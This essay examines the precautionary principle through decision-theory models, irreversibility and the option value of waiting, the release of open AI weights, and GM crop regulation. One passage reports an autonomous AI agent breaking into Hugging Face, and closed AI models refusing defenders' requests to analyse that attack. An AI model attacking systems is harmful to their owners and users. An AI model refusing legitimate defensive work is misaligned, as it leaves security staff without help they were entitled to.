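In 2006 Martin Peterson argued that precaution conflicts with other rules that a rational person should accept. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem 2017) sets out the stronger of Peterson's two theorems, which has four conditions.

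- **Precaution.** If two options could lead to equally bad catastrophes, and one is sufficiently more likely to do so, prefer the other. This applies only if neither catastrophe is negligibly unlikely.
- **Trade-offs.** If an ordinary outcome becomes more likely relative to a better ordinary outcome, some noticeable fall in the likelihood of catastrophe exactly makes up for it.
- **Dominance.** If one option turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, do not prefer the other.
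- **Ordering.** The decision-maker can rank all the options, and the ranking does not run in a circle.

Peterson proved that nobody can satisfy all four conditions at once. He considers the last three reasonable, so he concludes that precaution cannot be a rule for choosing actions, although it may still guide beliefs.

An example that Boyer-Kassem adapts from Steel shows where the conflict lies. Here −10 can stand for the catastrophe.

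| Outcome | +10 | +5 | −5 | −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Option B | 15% | 35% | 35% | 15% |

Option B has a smaller chance of both the best outcome and the worst. The two options have the same expected value, 0, so someone who compares them by expected value is indifferent. But if a difference of ten percentage points in the chance of the worst outcome is large enough, the precaution condition requires B.

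Boyer-Kassem's most important objection is that the trade-off condition assumes ordinary gains can make up for any outcome, however bad, which supporters of precaution deny. He also points out that the theorem requires a list of possible outcomes, so it does not cover ignorance. His remaining objection is that Peterson's precaution condition compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each option. He imagines two ways of repairing a leak at a nuclear power plant. Suppose one kills the repair team in a single scenario with a 20% chance, while the other kills it in four scenarios with a 10% chance each. The condition compares 20% with 10% and favours the second method, which is twice as likely to kill the team.

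Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, proves a version of the theorem that avoids much of this criticism. It does not assume that people can compare every pair of outcomes or likelihoods, and it drops dominance and ordering. It also uses a much weaker trade-off condition, which requires only that there is at least one pair of options, with the same possible outcomes, in which the option sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe is still acceptable. Even this weaker condition contradicts the precaution condition. Stewart also doubts that the principle has any interesting use under ignorance unless someone can at least roughly describe the outcomes.

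The new theorem's conclusion is harder to avoid but less surprising, because one condition implies that the clearly more dangerous option is never acceptable and the other implies that it sometimes is. A proof can show that we must give up one of these conditions, but not which one. In practice, governments do accept such trade-offs. For example, a government that allows a large dam above a town accepts some chance of catastrophe in return for electricity.

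Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, finds problems with two ways that supporters of precaution could make the rule less absolute. One way is to ignore small differences in the chance of catastrophe. A regulator might then have circular preferences, accepting a rise from 1% to 1.1% in return for some ordinary gain, then a rise to 1.2% for another gain, and so on up to 3%, while refusing to go from 1% to 3% in one step.

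The other way is to ignore any chance of catastrophe below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1% and the regulator approves twenty unrelated products, each with a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is about 9.5%. Stefánsson concludes that a regulator with such a threshold would have to evaluate together every policy or product it will ever consider, which is impossible. Products normally reach regulators one by one, so this problem could arise in almost any approval system.

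Stewart explores a different solution, based on the philosopher Isaac Levi's work, that applies the two kinds of reasoning in turn. The regulator first keeps every option that has the highest expected value under at least one reasonable estimate of the probabilities, then uses a more cautious rule to choose among them. In the release table, the experts' estimates of 2% and 20% lie on either side of the break-even point, so the regulator keeps both options and then chooses the ban under maximin. If all reasonable estimates lay between 2% and 8%, the regulator would keep only release. This seems about right, because precaution would determine the decision only when the experts' disagreement affects which option has the highest expected value.

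### The argument from ruin

Some harms may be too large for cost-benefit analysis. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that GM crops threaten "ruin", meaning a loss from which there is no recovery, as when a gambler loses everything or a species goes extinct. They would apply the principle only where ruin could spread through a whole system, as in the extinction of humanity. For local harms, they accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

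They argue that ruin is permanent, so its harm is infinite and no finite benefit can outweigh any chance of it. In the release table, replacing −100 with minus infinity would make release wrong at any probability of that outcome above zero. They add that repeated small chances of ruin eventually make it almost certain, and that direct evidence of ruin always arrives too late.

Taleb and colleagues contrast GM crops with nuclear power. A reactor accident can do great damage, but the damage is mostly local and well studied, so cost-benefit analysis works for nuclear power on a small scale. GM crops can spread uncontrollably and cross with wild plants, and they enter much of the food supply. By 2014 they made up almost 90% of the maize and 94% of the soybeans in the United States. Taleb and colleagues argue that in traditional breeding, harmful varieties tend to die out locally over a long period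 of selection. Genetic engineering skips that period, and planting a single crop over huge areas can spread a mistake everywhere.

The claim that repeated small risks eventually lead to ruin is right if the risks are independent and constant in size. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of ruin becomes 63% after 10,000 independent trials and 99% after about 46,000. But often we are unsure whether a particular crop is dangerous at all. If there is an 8% chance that it is, growing it for twenty years does not push that figure towards 100%. The risk does accumulate as new crops are introduced, but eventual ruin is certain only if the risk from each new crop shrinks too slowly over time.

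Treating ruin as an infinite loss also brings back Manson's objection, because a ban could conceivably lead to ruin too. Taleb and colleagues answer that they mean only genuine systemic risks, and that many other risks can be treated as practically zero because life on Earth has survived trillions of natural variations. A very large finite loss would give most of the same protection and avoid the objection. If the loss in the release table were a million, release would have a positive expected value only if the chance of harm was below about one in 100,000. But the regulator would then need evidence about a very small probability, which Taleb and colleagues think it cannot get.

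Defenders of GM crops mainly reject the premise that these crops carry any risk of ruin, and Kershen and Miller's view of genetic engineering directly contradicts that premise. The weakest point in the argument is probably the step from spreading to ruin. A gene can spread widely and do little damage, and Taleb and colleagues do not describe how a GM crop would destroy humanity or the biosphere. They consider this unnecessary because scientists can show that a system is connected enough to spread harm without knowing what the harm would be. This test is loose enough to apply to many other things. For instance, Taleb and colleagues exempt antibiotics as long as their use stays local, but doctors use antibiotics all over the world and resistance spreads between bacteria.

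Defenders of GM crops can't rely on the past safety record alone, either. Taleb and colleagues compare that argument to calling Russian roulette safe because the gun did not fire last time. If we treat each year as an independent trial, thirty years without a global disaster would rule out only an annual chance above roughly 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Knowledge of what the added genes do and how the plants behave outside fields is therefore better evidence than the number of safe years.

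Taleb and colleagues do not discuss AI, but their disputed premise looks stronger for the most capable open-weight models than for GM crops, because people can describe a route to a global disaster. A model might help somebody make a pathogen that spreads by itself, and Bengio and colleagues describe developers who could not rule out that their models would help with biological weapons. Weights also cross borders more easily than seed. However, weights have no effect until somebody runs them, and even an attack that killed millions of people would not meet Taleb and colleagues' definition of ruin.

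Even if the premise is true for some AI models, it does not follow that a government should ban their open release. A ban removes the chance of ruin only if the same disaster can't happen another way. If an attacker could get similar help from a closed model or from stolen weights, both banning and allowing open release would leave some chance of ruin. Treating ruin as infinitely bad would then make the two options equally bad, so the regulator would still have to compare the probability of ruin under each.

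## Irreversible choices and the value of waiting

Under the decision rules compared so far, the regulator chooses once whether to release a product or ban it. Most regulators can also delay the choice to collect more evidence. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what they are likely to learn, what is lost by waiting and how far they could still reverse a mistake.

Economists first analysed the value of waiting in decisions about land. Suppose a government can clear a forest for farming or leave it standing. It knows roughly what the crops would earn, but not what the forest's unstudied species are worth. If it leaves the forest standing, it can still clear it later, but it can't undo the clearing. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that a government that expects to learn more should be more reluctant to clear the land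 than one that expects to learn nothing. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year and called it the "irreversibility effect". The gain from delaying an irreversible decision until better information arrives is called the *quasi-option value*.

### Adding a year's delay to the release table

In the release table, releasing the product now has a 92% chance of gaining 10 and an 8% chance of losing 100, so its expected value is 1.2, compared with 0 for a ban. Suppose that waiting a year reduces the gain from 10 to 8, and that a test during the year reveals whether the product is harmful. The regulator then releases it only if it is harmless, so the expected value of waiting is 0.92 × 8 = 7.36. The quasi-option value is the gain from waiting over the best immediate choice, 7.36 − 1.2 = 6.16.

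*Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments* (Graham-Tomasi, 1985) restates Arrow and Fisher's rule in a way that makes the source of this number clearer. Acting at once is right only if the early gain exceeds the expected loss in the cases where the decision-maker would later want to undo the decision. Releasing the product a year early has a 92% chance of gaining 2, or 1.84 on average, and an 8% chance of losing 100, or 8 on average. The expected loss is therefore larger by 6.16, as before.

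Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different answers.

| Assumption | Release now | Wait a year | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test reveals the truth | 1.2 | 7.36 | Wait |
| The test reveals nothing | 1.2 | 0 | Release |
| The test is right 60% of the time | 1.2 | 1.22 | About equal |
| The test reveals the truth, but the delay costs 9 of the 10 | 1.2 | 0.92 | Release |
| The test reveals the truth, but a recall limits the total loss to 5 | 8.8 | 7.36 | Release |

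If the test is uninformative, the regulator faces the same odds a year later with less to gain. Release would then be worth 0.92 × 8 − 0.08 × 100 = −0.64, so the regulator would ban the product and end up with 0. But because the possible loss is so large, even a test that is right only slightly more than 60% of the time, for harmless and harmful products alike, justifies the delay. If each further year reduces the benefit of release by another 2, a perfect test is worth waiting four years for, but not five.

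The possibility of a recall matters at least as much as the quality of the test. If a recall limits the total loss from a harmful product to 5, releasing now is worth 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 5 = 8.8. Waiting for the perfect test is better only if a harmful product would cause a loss of more than 23 after any recall. A recall limits the loss only if somebody notices the harm in time and traces it to the product, which may be the hardest part.

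According to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, analysts sometimes wrongly add quasi-option value to a project's other benefits. A regulator that has compared waiting with the other options has already counted this value. Estimates of its size in real decisions are few and inconsistent. In a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica, quasi-option value mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forest's benefits to other countries. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the value of being able to learn before committing was more than three quarters of what they would pay for the improvement.

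### When expected learning does not justify caution

In the release table, the choice is all-or-nothing and the regulator is risk-neutral. The case for caution is less clear if a society decides *how much* of a product to use and the harm builds up with use.

In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) ask which of two societies should initially use less of a possibly toxic product. Both use the product over two periods and start with the same beliefs about its toxicity, but only one expects new scientific findings before the second period. The damage arrives in the second period and depends on how much of the product has accumulated by then.

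The society that expects findings can adapt its later use to them. This makes it better off on average, which lets it use more now. But its future use also becomes more variable, because it will use more after good news and less after bad news. A society that likes to prepare for an uncertain future will therefore use less now. The strength of the first effect depends on *risk aversion*, and the strength of the second on *prudence*, the tendency to save more when future income becomes less certain.

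If v(x) is the value of consuming an amount x in the second period, risk aversion is A = −v″/v′ and prudence is P = −v‴/v″. Gollier and colleagues prove that better information justifies more caution today only if P is at least 2A. In one standard family of functions, A = γ/x and P = (γ + 1)/x, where the number γ measures aversion to risk. Prudence is then always greater than risk aversion, but more than twice as great only if γ is below 1.

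Nobody knows whether γ is below 1. Gollier and colleagues report estimates from 0.1 to 100, and say that a value of around 30 would be needed to explain why shares have earned so much more than safe assets. The prospect of learning is a reason to use more of the product now if γ is above 1, and makes no difference if γ is exactly 1. For many other functions, P ≥ 2A guarantees more caution only for certain kinds of risk, such as small ones or those with two possible levels of damage.

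Irreversibility strengthens the case for caution. Gollier and colleagues add a rule that nobody can remove the accumulated substance faster than it decays naturally, and show that this always favours using less at the start. In their simulation with γ = 0.5, going from no information to the best information they considered cuts initial use from 10 to 4 without the rule, and to less than 2 with it. With γ = 2, the rule's effect opposes the effect that better information has without it, so better information sometimes lowers initial use and sometimes raises it. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reaches the compatible conclusion that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than economists had recognised but fails when people are very reluctant to shift consumption between periods.

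A society with a high γ may still be justified in strictly limiting a possible poison because of what it already knows. The theorem is only about whether the *prospect* of learning more is a further reason to hold back, as one might infer from Arrow and Fisher's forest example.

The simpler all-or-nothing model probably fits the release of an AI model's weights better, since a developer either publishes them or doesn't. The theorem is more relevant to GM crops, since a country can choose how many hectares to plant, and it may also be relevant to how widely people use AI. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) find that when society can learn about the risks of a technology such as generative AI over time, it is best to adopt it gradually, typically starting slowly and then speeding up.

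Findings about today's AI models may not apply to later ones. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) analyses when to pause development for safety research. In its model, knowledge keeps a fraction e^(−dΔF) of its value after a capability gain of ΔF, where d measures how badly the knowledge transfers. If half the value survives a gain of one unit, an eighth survives a gain of three. Stronger models may also make the research more productive. Both points favour a later pause, but delaying it leaves people exposed to the hazards of the earlier models, so the best timing depends on how quickly knowledge goes out of date.

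### What counts as irreversible

The political scientist Meira Hanson, in *Comment on Demont, Wesseler and Tollens*, complains that economists blur the distinction between irreversibility and the irreversibility effect. Irreversibility is a property of effects on health or nature, while the irreversibility effect is a change in the value of a project when more information is on the way.

An effect can be defined as irreversible to the extent that it remains after people have stopped the activity and done their best to undo it. In the release table, the irreversible loss from a harmful product is 100 if nobody can recall it, and 5 if a recall can limit the total loss to 5. An effect can be partly irreversible. For example, a replanted forest may look much like the old one but still lack some of its species.

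A temporary biological change can also cause an irreversible loss. If insects evolve resistance to the Bt protein and farmers stop planting Bt maize, the insects may become susceptible again, so many biologists consider susceptibility a renewable resource. Demont, Wesseler and Tollens respond in *Irreversible costs and benefits of transgenic crops* with a hypothetical example in which resistance eliminates the crop's benefits for three years, costs a further €1,600 in present value and then disappears for good. Planting immediately is worth €60 and waiting a year is worth €171, because nobody can recover the €1,600. The farmer in this example learns next year's prices by waiting, and Hanson points out that this leaves open how uncertainty about the ecological costs themselves enters the calculation.

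The escape of genes from a crop is irreversible in some cases but not in others. *The Option Value of Scientific Uncertainty on Pest-Resistance Development of Transgenic Crops* describes earlier economic models in which possible gene drift was the irreversible cost. But escaped genes can die out, as the example of volunteer plants shows. These grow from seed that an earlier crop left in the soil. If half the buried seeds die each year and the farmer kills every volunteer before it sets seed, only about one of a thousand seeds will be left after ten years. If the farmer misses some, the volunteers can keep replacing themselves.

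Whether the gene persists in a wild relative depends largely on whether it helps the plant. Suppose plants with the gene leave 5% more offspring than plants without it. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers then doubles about every 14 generations, and it keeps rising after farmers abandon the crop. If carriers leave 5% fewer offspring, the ratio halves about as quickly. Herbicide tolerance helps a plant only where people spray that herbicide, so the same gene might spread along a sprayed railway line and die out in a meadow. A gene for insect resistance could help wherever insects limit the plant's growth. However, a gene could persist in a wild population for centuries without doing any damage that people care about.

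Published model weights are certain to persist. Tse and colleagues point out that a developer who keeps a model closed can still release it later, but cannot undo a release. Altered copies also persist, so one person who removes the safeguards can pass the altered model on to everyone else.

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible by the definition above, but its effect on what attackers can do may be mostly temporary. Once newer models do the same things better, deleting every copy of an old one would change very little. AISI found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, so a model's advantage may last for months rather than decades. An attack during those months can still do permanent damage, and the danger grows if the newer model is also open and more dangerous.

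### What a ban can lose for good

Delay also causes irreversible losses. The regulator never recovers the 2 it gives up in the release table, and if golden rice would have saved a child's sight, approving the rice some years later does not restore it. Hanson argues that any decision about GM crops, including a refusal, is irreversible in some sense, and that the central political question is who bears the burdens and who gets the benefits.

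Demont and colleagues also count *irreversible benefits*, which last even if the activity stops. For example, using less pesticide can reduce lasting damage to farmers' health. They treat each euro of irreversible benefit as cancelling a euro of irreversible cost, which can change a decision. In their example, a sugar-beet farmer has to spend €1,600 on a planting machine that nobody will buy back. Investing now is worth €400, while waiting a year to see the price of beet is worth €636. With a one-off grant of €500, the figures become €900 and €864, so the farmer should invest now.

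Hanson doubts that this arithmetic works for effects on health and biodiversity, where a gain of one kind may not make up for a loss of another kind. The objection seems right for some losses, but a government that refuses to weigh them against gains still has to decide whether to approve the crop.

Demont and colleagues apply the method to herbicide-tolerant sugar beet in the EU, which at the time had an unofficial moratorium on new GM crops. They estimate reversible benefits of €199 per hectare a year. To allow for the value of waiting, they divide this by a "hurdle rate" of 1.67, then add a small irreversible benefit from using less pesticide. The result, €121 per hectare a year, is the highest irreversible cost at which approval is still worthwhile. Since this is 76 times the irreversible benefit, they doubt that the true cost is so high. However, the crop's total social gain is only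 about one euro a year per household. If the average household would pay that much to avoid the irreversible risks, approval would not be worthwhile. The calculation doesn't establish whether the irreversible costs are that high.

Hanson suggests that when the worry about a GM crop is ignorance, the necessary knowledge may come only from growing the crop widely. Waiting would then reveal nothing, though a small trial can supply some of the evidence. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes a similar sequence for AI, in which a regulator can release a system immediately or run a limited experiment first and use the results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. For an open-weight model, the experiment has to come before publication.

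### Whom withholding delays

In the release table, nothing harmful happens while the regulator waits. That may not be true of AI, because a determined attacker might steal the weights, copy a closed model's abilities by training on its answers, or download a comparable model from another country. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this possibility and argues that withholding delays only people who can't get a similar capability another way.

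Commey divides a model's potential users into sophisticated adversaries (such as state agencies and organised criminals), opportunistic attackers with few resources, and defenders (such as the volunteers who maintain widely used software). If the developer withholds the weights, each group finds an adequate substitute at a random time. The chance of finding one in any short period is constant, at a rate of λ per year, so the average wait is 1/λ years. Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years.

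The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). If the model gives a group an amount of capability q, immediate release therefore raises the group's expected capability at that date by q × e^(−λt). The table shows the result after one year, assuming the model is equally useful to every group.

| Group | Substitute rate per year | Chance of a substitute within a year | Capability that release adds |
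|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 61% | 0.39q |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 50% | 0.50q |
| Opportunists | Near 0 | Near 0 | Nearly q |

Releasing a model's weights helps defenders more than it helps sophisticated adversaries, because more of the adversaries would have found a substitute anyway. In the extreme case, where a state already has an equivalent model, withholding the weights does not reduce that state's capabilities and may leave defenders with fewer tools.

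One incident in 2026 shows how defenders can lose out. An autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the company's security staff asked leading closed models to help analyse the attack. The models refused because the requests contained real attack code, so the staff finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on their own machines. Commey does not generalise from this incident because nobody has measured how often such refusals happen or how long they delay a response.

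Whether defenders or sophisticated adversaries gain more from release also depends on how useful the model is to each group and how quickly each finds substitutes. At the baseline rates, adversaries gain more if the model is at least 29% more useful to them than to defenders. They also gain more if defenders, rather than adversaries, find substitutes quickly. With substitution rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, adversaries gain about 3.7 times as much from release as defenders do.

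Release may do more harm than good even when defenders gain more than sophisticated adversaries, mainly because of the opportunists. Suppose a unit of capability prevents as much harm in a defender's hands as it causes in a sophisticated adversary's. Release then has a net benefit of 0.11q before counting the opportunists, who gain nearly q. The net benefit becomes negative if a unit of capability does more than about a ninth as much harm in an opportunist's hands as in a sophisticated adversary's. Commey says a full comparison also has to include the other benefits of openness and any lasting losses.

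### A head start for defenders

A developer can also give the model to selected defenders first and publish the weights later. Commey calls this a defender-first window. It gives defenders an exclusive head start only if they finish putting protection in place before sophisticated adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy protection at a rate μ and the window lasts τ years, the probability of this is

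μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where λ is the adversaries' substitute rate. In Commey's baseline, μ is 2.5 a year, so deployment takes just under five months on average. A six-month window then succeeds about 60% of the time and a one-year window about 70%, but no window, however long, does better than 72%. If deployment takes two years on average and adversaries need only three months to find a substitute, a one-year window succeeds 11% of the time and making it longer adds almost nothing. In that situation the developer would do more good by helping defenders install their patches faster than by delaying publication.

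Commey then compares four policies: controlled access, a defender-first window, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. In the baseline, the defender-first window ranks first, narrowly ahead of open weights with safeguards. Across 2,048 other combinations of assumptions, open weights with safeguards are best in 44%, the window in 31%, controlled access in 18% and minimally restricted weights in 7%. Commey chose the ranges for these assumptions as illustrations and did not estimate them from data, so the percentages are not probabilities. With wider ranges, open weights with safeguards are best in 33% of cases and controlled access in 32%.

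Some of the simplifications could also change the ranking. Commey assumes that the groups find substitutes independently, but a single leak could supply attackers and defenders on the same day. Commey also treats each substitute as either adequate or useless, whereas a real one may be good at finding software flaws and bad at fixing them. In the baseline, everyone can use the weights as soon as they are public. But Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model Kimi K3, recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips, which few small defenders own. When Commey adds delays between release and use to the baseline, immediate release with safeguards beats the defender-first window only if defenders start using the weights sooner than sophisticated adversaries do.

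## How regulators assess a genetically modified crop

Waiting for evidence about a GM crop helps only if someone collects it, and European and American law both give most of that work to the company that wants to sell the seed. But European and American regulators differ in which plants they review and what questions they ask about them.

### What triggers a review

The EU decides whether a plant needs review as a genetically modified (GM) crop by how it was made. *Directive 2001/18/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) defines a genetically modified organism as one with genetic changes that mating and natural recombination would not produce, and lists techniques that count. It exempts older techniques with a long safety record, such as inducing mutations with chemicals or radiation. European farmers can therefore grow oilseed rape that tolerates a weedkiller through such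 a mutation without any GM assessment, while rape that tolerates a weedkiller because of an inserted gene needs a full one. A 2026 regulation loosens the rules for many gene-edited plants. The technique matters mainly in deciding whether a plant needs GM review, since, as Purnhagen and Wesseler point out, the authorisation itself is about the product.

The United States began from the opposite principle, that products should be regulated by their characteristics and potential risks, whatever process produced them. The Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026) describes this as the central idea of the Coordinated Framework, which the White House published in 1986 and which divided the regulation of biotechnology among existing agencies under existing laws. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) handles risks to plant health, the EPA handles pesticides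 (including any that a plant makes for itself), and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles food and feed. A company with a new Bt maize deals with all three, although its consultation with the FDA is voluntary.

In practice the American trigger also depends on technique. USDA's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) regulates a genetically engineered plant if it contains genetic material from a plant pest, or if APHIS has reason to think the plant is itself a pest. Many early GM crops met the first test because their developers used *Agrobacterium*, a bacterium that causes tumours in plants, to insert the new gene. In 2011 the lawn-care company Scotts made a herbicide-tolerant bluegrass with a gene gun and no pest DNA, and APHIS concluded that it had no authority over the grass. So whether a trait needed a permit could depend on how the gene was inserted, which is hard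 to justify on either principle. Canada comes closer to a product trigger, because its regulators review any plant with a novel trait, even one bred conventionally.

APHIS tried to fix this in 2020. Its new rule exempted many plants that conventional breeders could also have produced, and APHIS screened the rest for a plausible plant-pest risk. USDA said these reviews took about 41 days on average, while the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, complained that most engineered and gene-edited plants would escape oversight altogether. On 2 December 2024 a federal court in California threw out the rule because APHIS had broken the law on how agencies make rules. The older rules came back into force, and APHIS began accepting petitions for deregulation again in March 2025, according to its *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations*.

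This arrangement may not last. In May 2026, USDA asked the public in a Federal Register (2026) notice whether it should keep distinguishing GM organisms from conventional ones, adding that decades of reviews had not revealed a materially different set of plant-pest risks. Chemical Facility Security News' *APHIS Sends Biotechnology Efficiency IFR to OMB* (2026) reported in June that an interim rule had gone to the White House for review. The rule would exempt plants that EPA already regulates and products that APHIS has already cleared. APHIS now requires a new petition for each insertion of a gene, even if it has already cleared the same gene in the same crop.

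APHIS was still using the older procedure in November 2026. Bergeson (2026), in *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn*, describes a petition from the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred for an insect-resistant maize called COR121. APHIS compared the maize with the unmodified variety it came from and concluded in draft that it was unlikely to pose an increased plant-pest risk.

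In a petition like this, the company has to show that its plant does not pose a plant-pest risk. If the plant is unlikely to be a worse pest than its comparator, APHIS says that it has no jurisdiction and must stop regulating the plant. It cannot use other concerns to justify keeping a restriction.

### From the greenhouse to the market

The EU asks more broadly about any adverse effect on human health or the environment. Under the Directive's "step by step" principle, a developer gradually reduces a GM organism's containment and increases the scale of release, but only if the results so far indicate that the next step is safe. A GM product can go on sale only after satisfactory field tests in ecosystems that its use could affect.

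A genetically modified plant normally begins in a laboratory or greenhouse. To run a field trial, the company applies to the national authority of the country where the trial will be held and submits its own risk assessment, a monitoring plan and an emergency plan. The authority has 90 days to answer, not counting time spent waiting for more information, and the company may not plant without written consent. After the trial, the company must report its findings on risks to health and the environment.

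To sell the seed, the company applies to one national authority, which has another 90 days to write an assessment. If the authority is against the product, it rejects the application, although the company may try again in another country. If the authority is in favour, the other governments and the European Commission have 60 days to object. If nobody does, or if they settle their differences within 105 days, the first authority's consent is valid throughout the EU for up to ten years. If an objection stands, the EU's scientific advisers give an opinion and the decision moves to the EU level, where the Commission proposes an answer and national governments vote on it. (Since 2004 companies have also been able to apply under a separate law on GM food and feed, with EFSA, the European Food Safety Authority, in charge of the assessment.)

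In terms of the release table, each step tests the crop at a small part of the full exposure. The method has two weaknesses. First, small trials miss rare effects. If a crop causes harm in one field in a thousand, a trial in 20 fields has a 98% chance of finding nothing. Second, the crop can escape from a trial. In 2006 traces of LL601, an experimental herbicide-tolerant rice, turned up in the American commercial rice crop, although the field trials had ended in 2001. Bayer, which owned the rice, later agreed to pay farmers $750 million.

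### One application in Europe

In 2001, Pioneer applied to Spain for permission for farmers to grow maize 1507 in the EU. The plant makes a Bt protein called Cry1F, which kills the stem-boring caterpillars that damage maize. Its assessment followed the same six steps that the Directive's current annex sets out, which the EU updated in 2018 to build on EFSA's guidance, according to biosafety.be's *EU regulatory framework*.

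The first step is *problem formulation*. Assessors compare the GM plant with a non-GM plant of similar genetic background grown in the same conditions, list the differences and ask what harm each one could do. The European Union forbids them to drop a possible harm at this stage merely because it is unlikely. They then decide what they want to protect, trace the route by which harm could reach it, and turn that route into testable hypotheses. For maize 1507, one such route was its pollen, which contains the Bt protein. Wind carries the pollen onto wild plants in and around the field, where the caterpillars of harmless butterflies and moths swallow it along with the leaves.

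In the second step, *hazard characterisation*, assessors suppose that the harm will occur and estimate how bad it would be. This was a serious question for maize 1507 because its pollen contains roughly 350 times as much Bt protein as that of MON 810, the Bt maize that farmers in Spain already grew. Few researchers had tested maize 1507's Bt protein, Cry1F, on European butterflies, so EFSA had to assume a range of sensitivities.

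The third step, *exposure characterisation*, is to estimate how likely the harm is. Here that depends on how much pollen lands on the leaves and whether the caterpillars are feeding when it falls. Joe Perry and colleagues built a mathematical model of this for MON 810 in 2010. They estimated that even in the worst case, the pollen would kill fewer than one in 1,572 caterpillars of two common butterflies, the peacock and the red admiral. EFSA (2011) recalibrated the model for maize 1507.

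In the fourth step, *risk characterisation*, EFSA concluded that under some growing conditions, maize 1507 pollen might put some highly sensitive species at risk. For the fifth step, *risk management*, it therefore recommended measures to limit their exposure. For example, a farmer can plant ordinary maize around the edge of the field to catch some of the pollen. EFSA later updated its advice on butterflies of conservation concern in *Risk management recommendations for NT Lepidoptera in protected habitats* (2015).

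The sixth step is an *overall conclusion*, which must set out the remaining uncertainty and what the company should monitor after approval. In case-specific monitoring, the company checks an assumption from the assessment, such as how many caterpillars encounter the pollen. General surveillance, the other kind of monitoring, is meant to catch effects that nobody predicted, so it is the part of the procedure that addresses ignorance. It may not do this very well, because for MON 810 it has relied largely on questionnaires to farmers, who could easily fail to notice that a moth had become scarcer.

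Britain's Advisory Committee on Releases to the Environment (ACRE) was less worried than EFSA. EFSA measured the harm in caterpillar deaths, but ACRE compared it with the harm farmers would otherwise do to the same insects by spraying insecticide. According to ACRE (2013), the uncertainty was whether any highly sensitive butterfly or moth, so far unidentified, met enough pollen to suffer more than it would from the sprays. ACRE had supported Pioneer's plan to monitor after approval in its earlier advice.

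Neither body could decide. In February 2014 national ministers discussed the application, which was by then thirteen years old. Nineteen of the 28 governments opposed it and five supported it, but under the EU's weighted voting neither side had enough votes. The rules left the decision to the Commission, which did not approve the maize, and another round of votes in 2017 also ended without a majority. The EU has permitted the maize to be imported and processed but not cultivated. An earlier EU moratorium had caused similar delay, and Ludlow, Falck-Zepeda and Smyth, in *Risk-appropriate, science-based innovation regulations are important*, criticise it as having no scientific basis.

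### Substantial equivalence

People also eat GM crops, and the standard method for testing a chemical does not work for a whole food. Toxicologists normally feed animals far more of a substance than anyone would consume. They cannot do this with potatoes, because a rat on a diet of almost nothing but potatoes becomes ill from malnutrition, whether or not the potatoes are GM.

In 1993 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, recommended in *Safety Evaluation of Foods Derived by Modern Biotechnology* that regulators compare a new food with an existing one. If the new food is "substantially equivalent" to the existing one, regulators can treat it in the same way with respect to safety. The reasoning is that people have eaten ordinary maize and soybeans for a long time, so whatever is the same in the GM version needs little further testing, and assessors can concentrate on the differences.

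The developer grows the GM plant and its conventional counterpart side by side and compares the composition of their harvests. The analysis covers basic nutrients such as protein, fat and fibre, as well as individual amino acids, fatty acids, vitamins and minerals. It also covers the crop's known natural poisons and anti-nutrients, such as glycoalkaloids in potatoes and the trypsin inhibitors that make raw soybeans hard to digest. Assessors separately check whether the new protein resembles known toxins or allergens and how quickly it breaks down in simulated stomach fluid.

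In *Beyond 'Substantial Equivalence'* (1999), Erik Millstone, Eric Brunner and Sue Mayer called the concept "pseudo-scientific" because nobody had defined how large a difference had to be before two foods stopped being equivalent. They argued that it gave regulators an excuse for not requiring biological, toxicological and immunological tests, even though a similar chemical composition doesn't show that a food is safe to eat. They also criticized Monsanto for testing glyphosate-tolerant soybeans that had been grown without glyphosate, although farmers would spray the crop and researchers knew that glyphosate could change a soybean's chemistry.

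Some critics suspected a commercial motive for not assessing GM foods like food additives. Regulators would then have applied the usual safety factor of 100. Even if rats had thrived on nothing but a GM food, it could have made up at most 1% of a person's diet, which would have ruled out any GM staple. This explains why companies wanted a different method, but regulators also had a good reason to want one, because conventional potatoes would fail the same test.

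Peter Kearns and Paul Mayers replied for the OECD that substantial equivalence was a tool for safety assessment and not a substitute for it. Codex Alimentarius, the UN's food-standards body, adopted this position in its 2003 guideline, which calls the concept a starting point and "not a safety assessment in itself".

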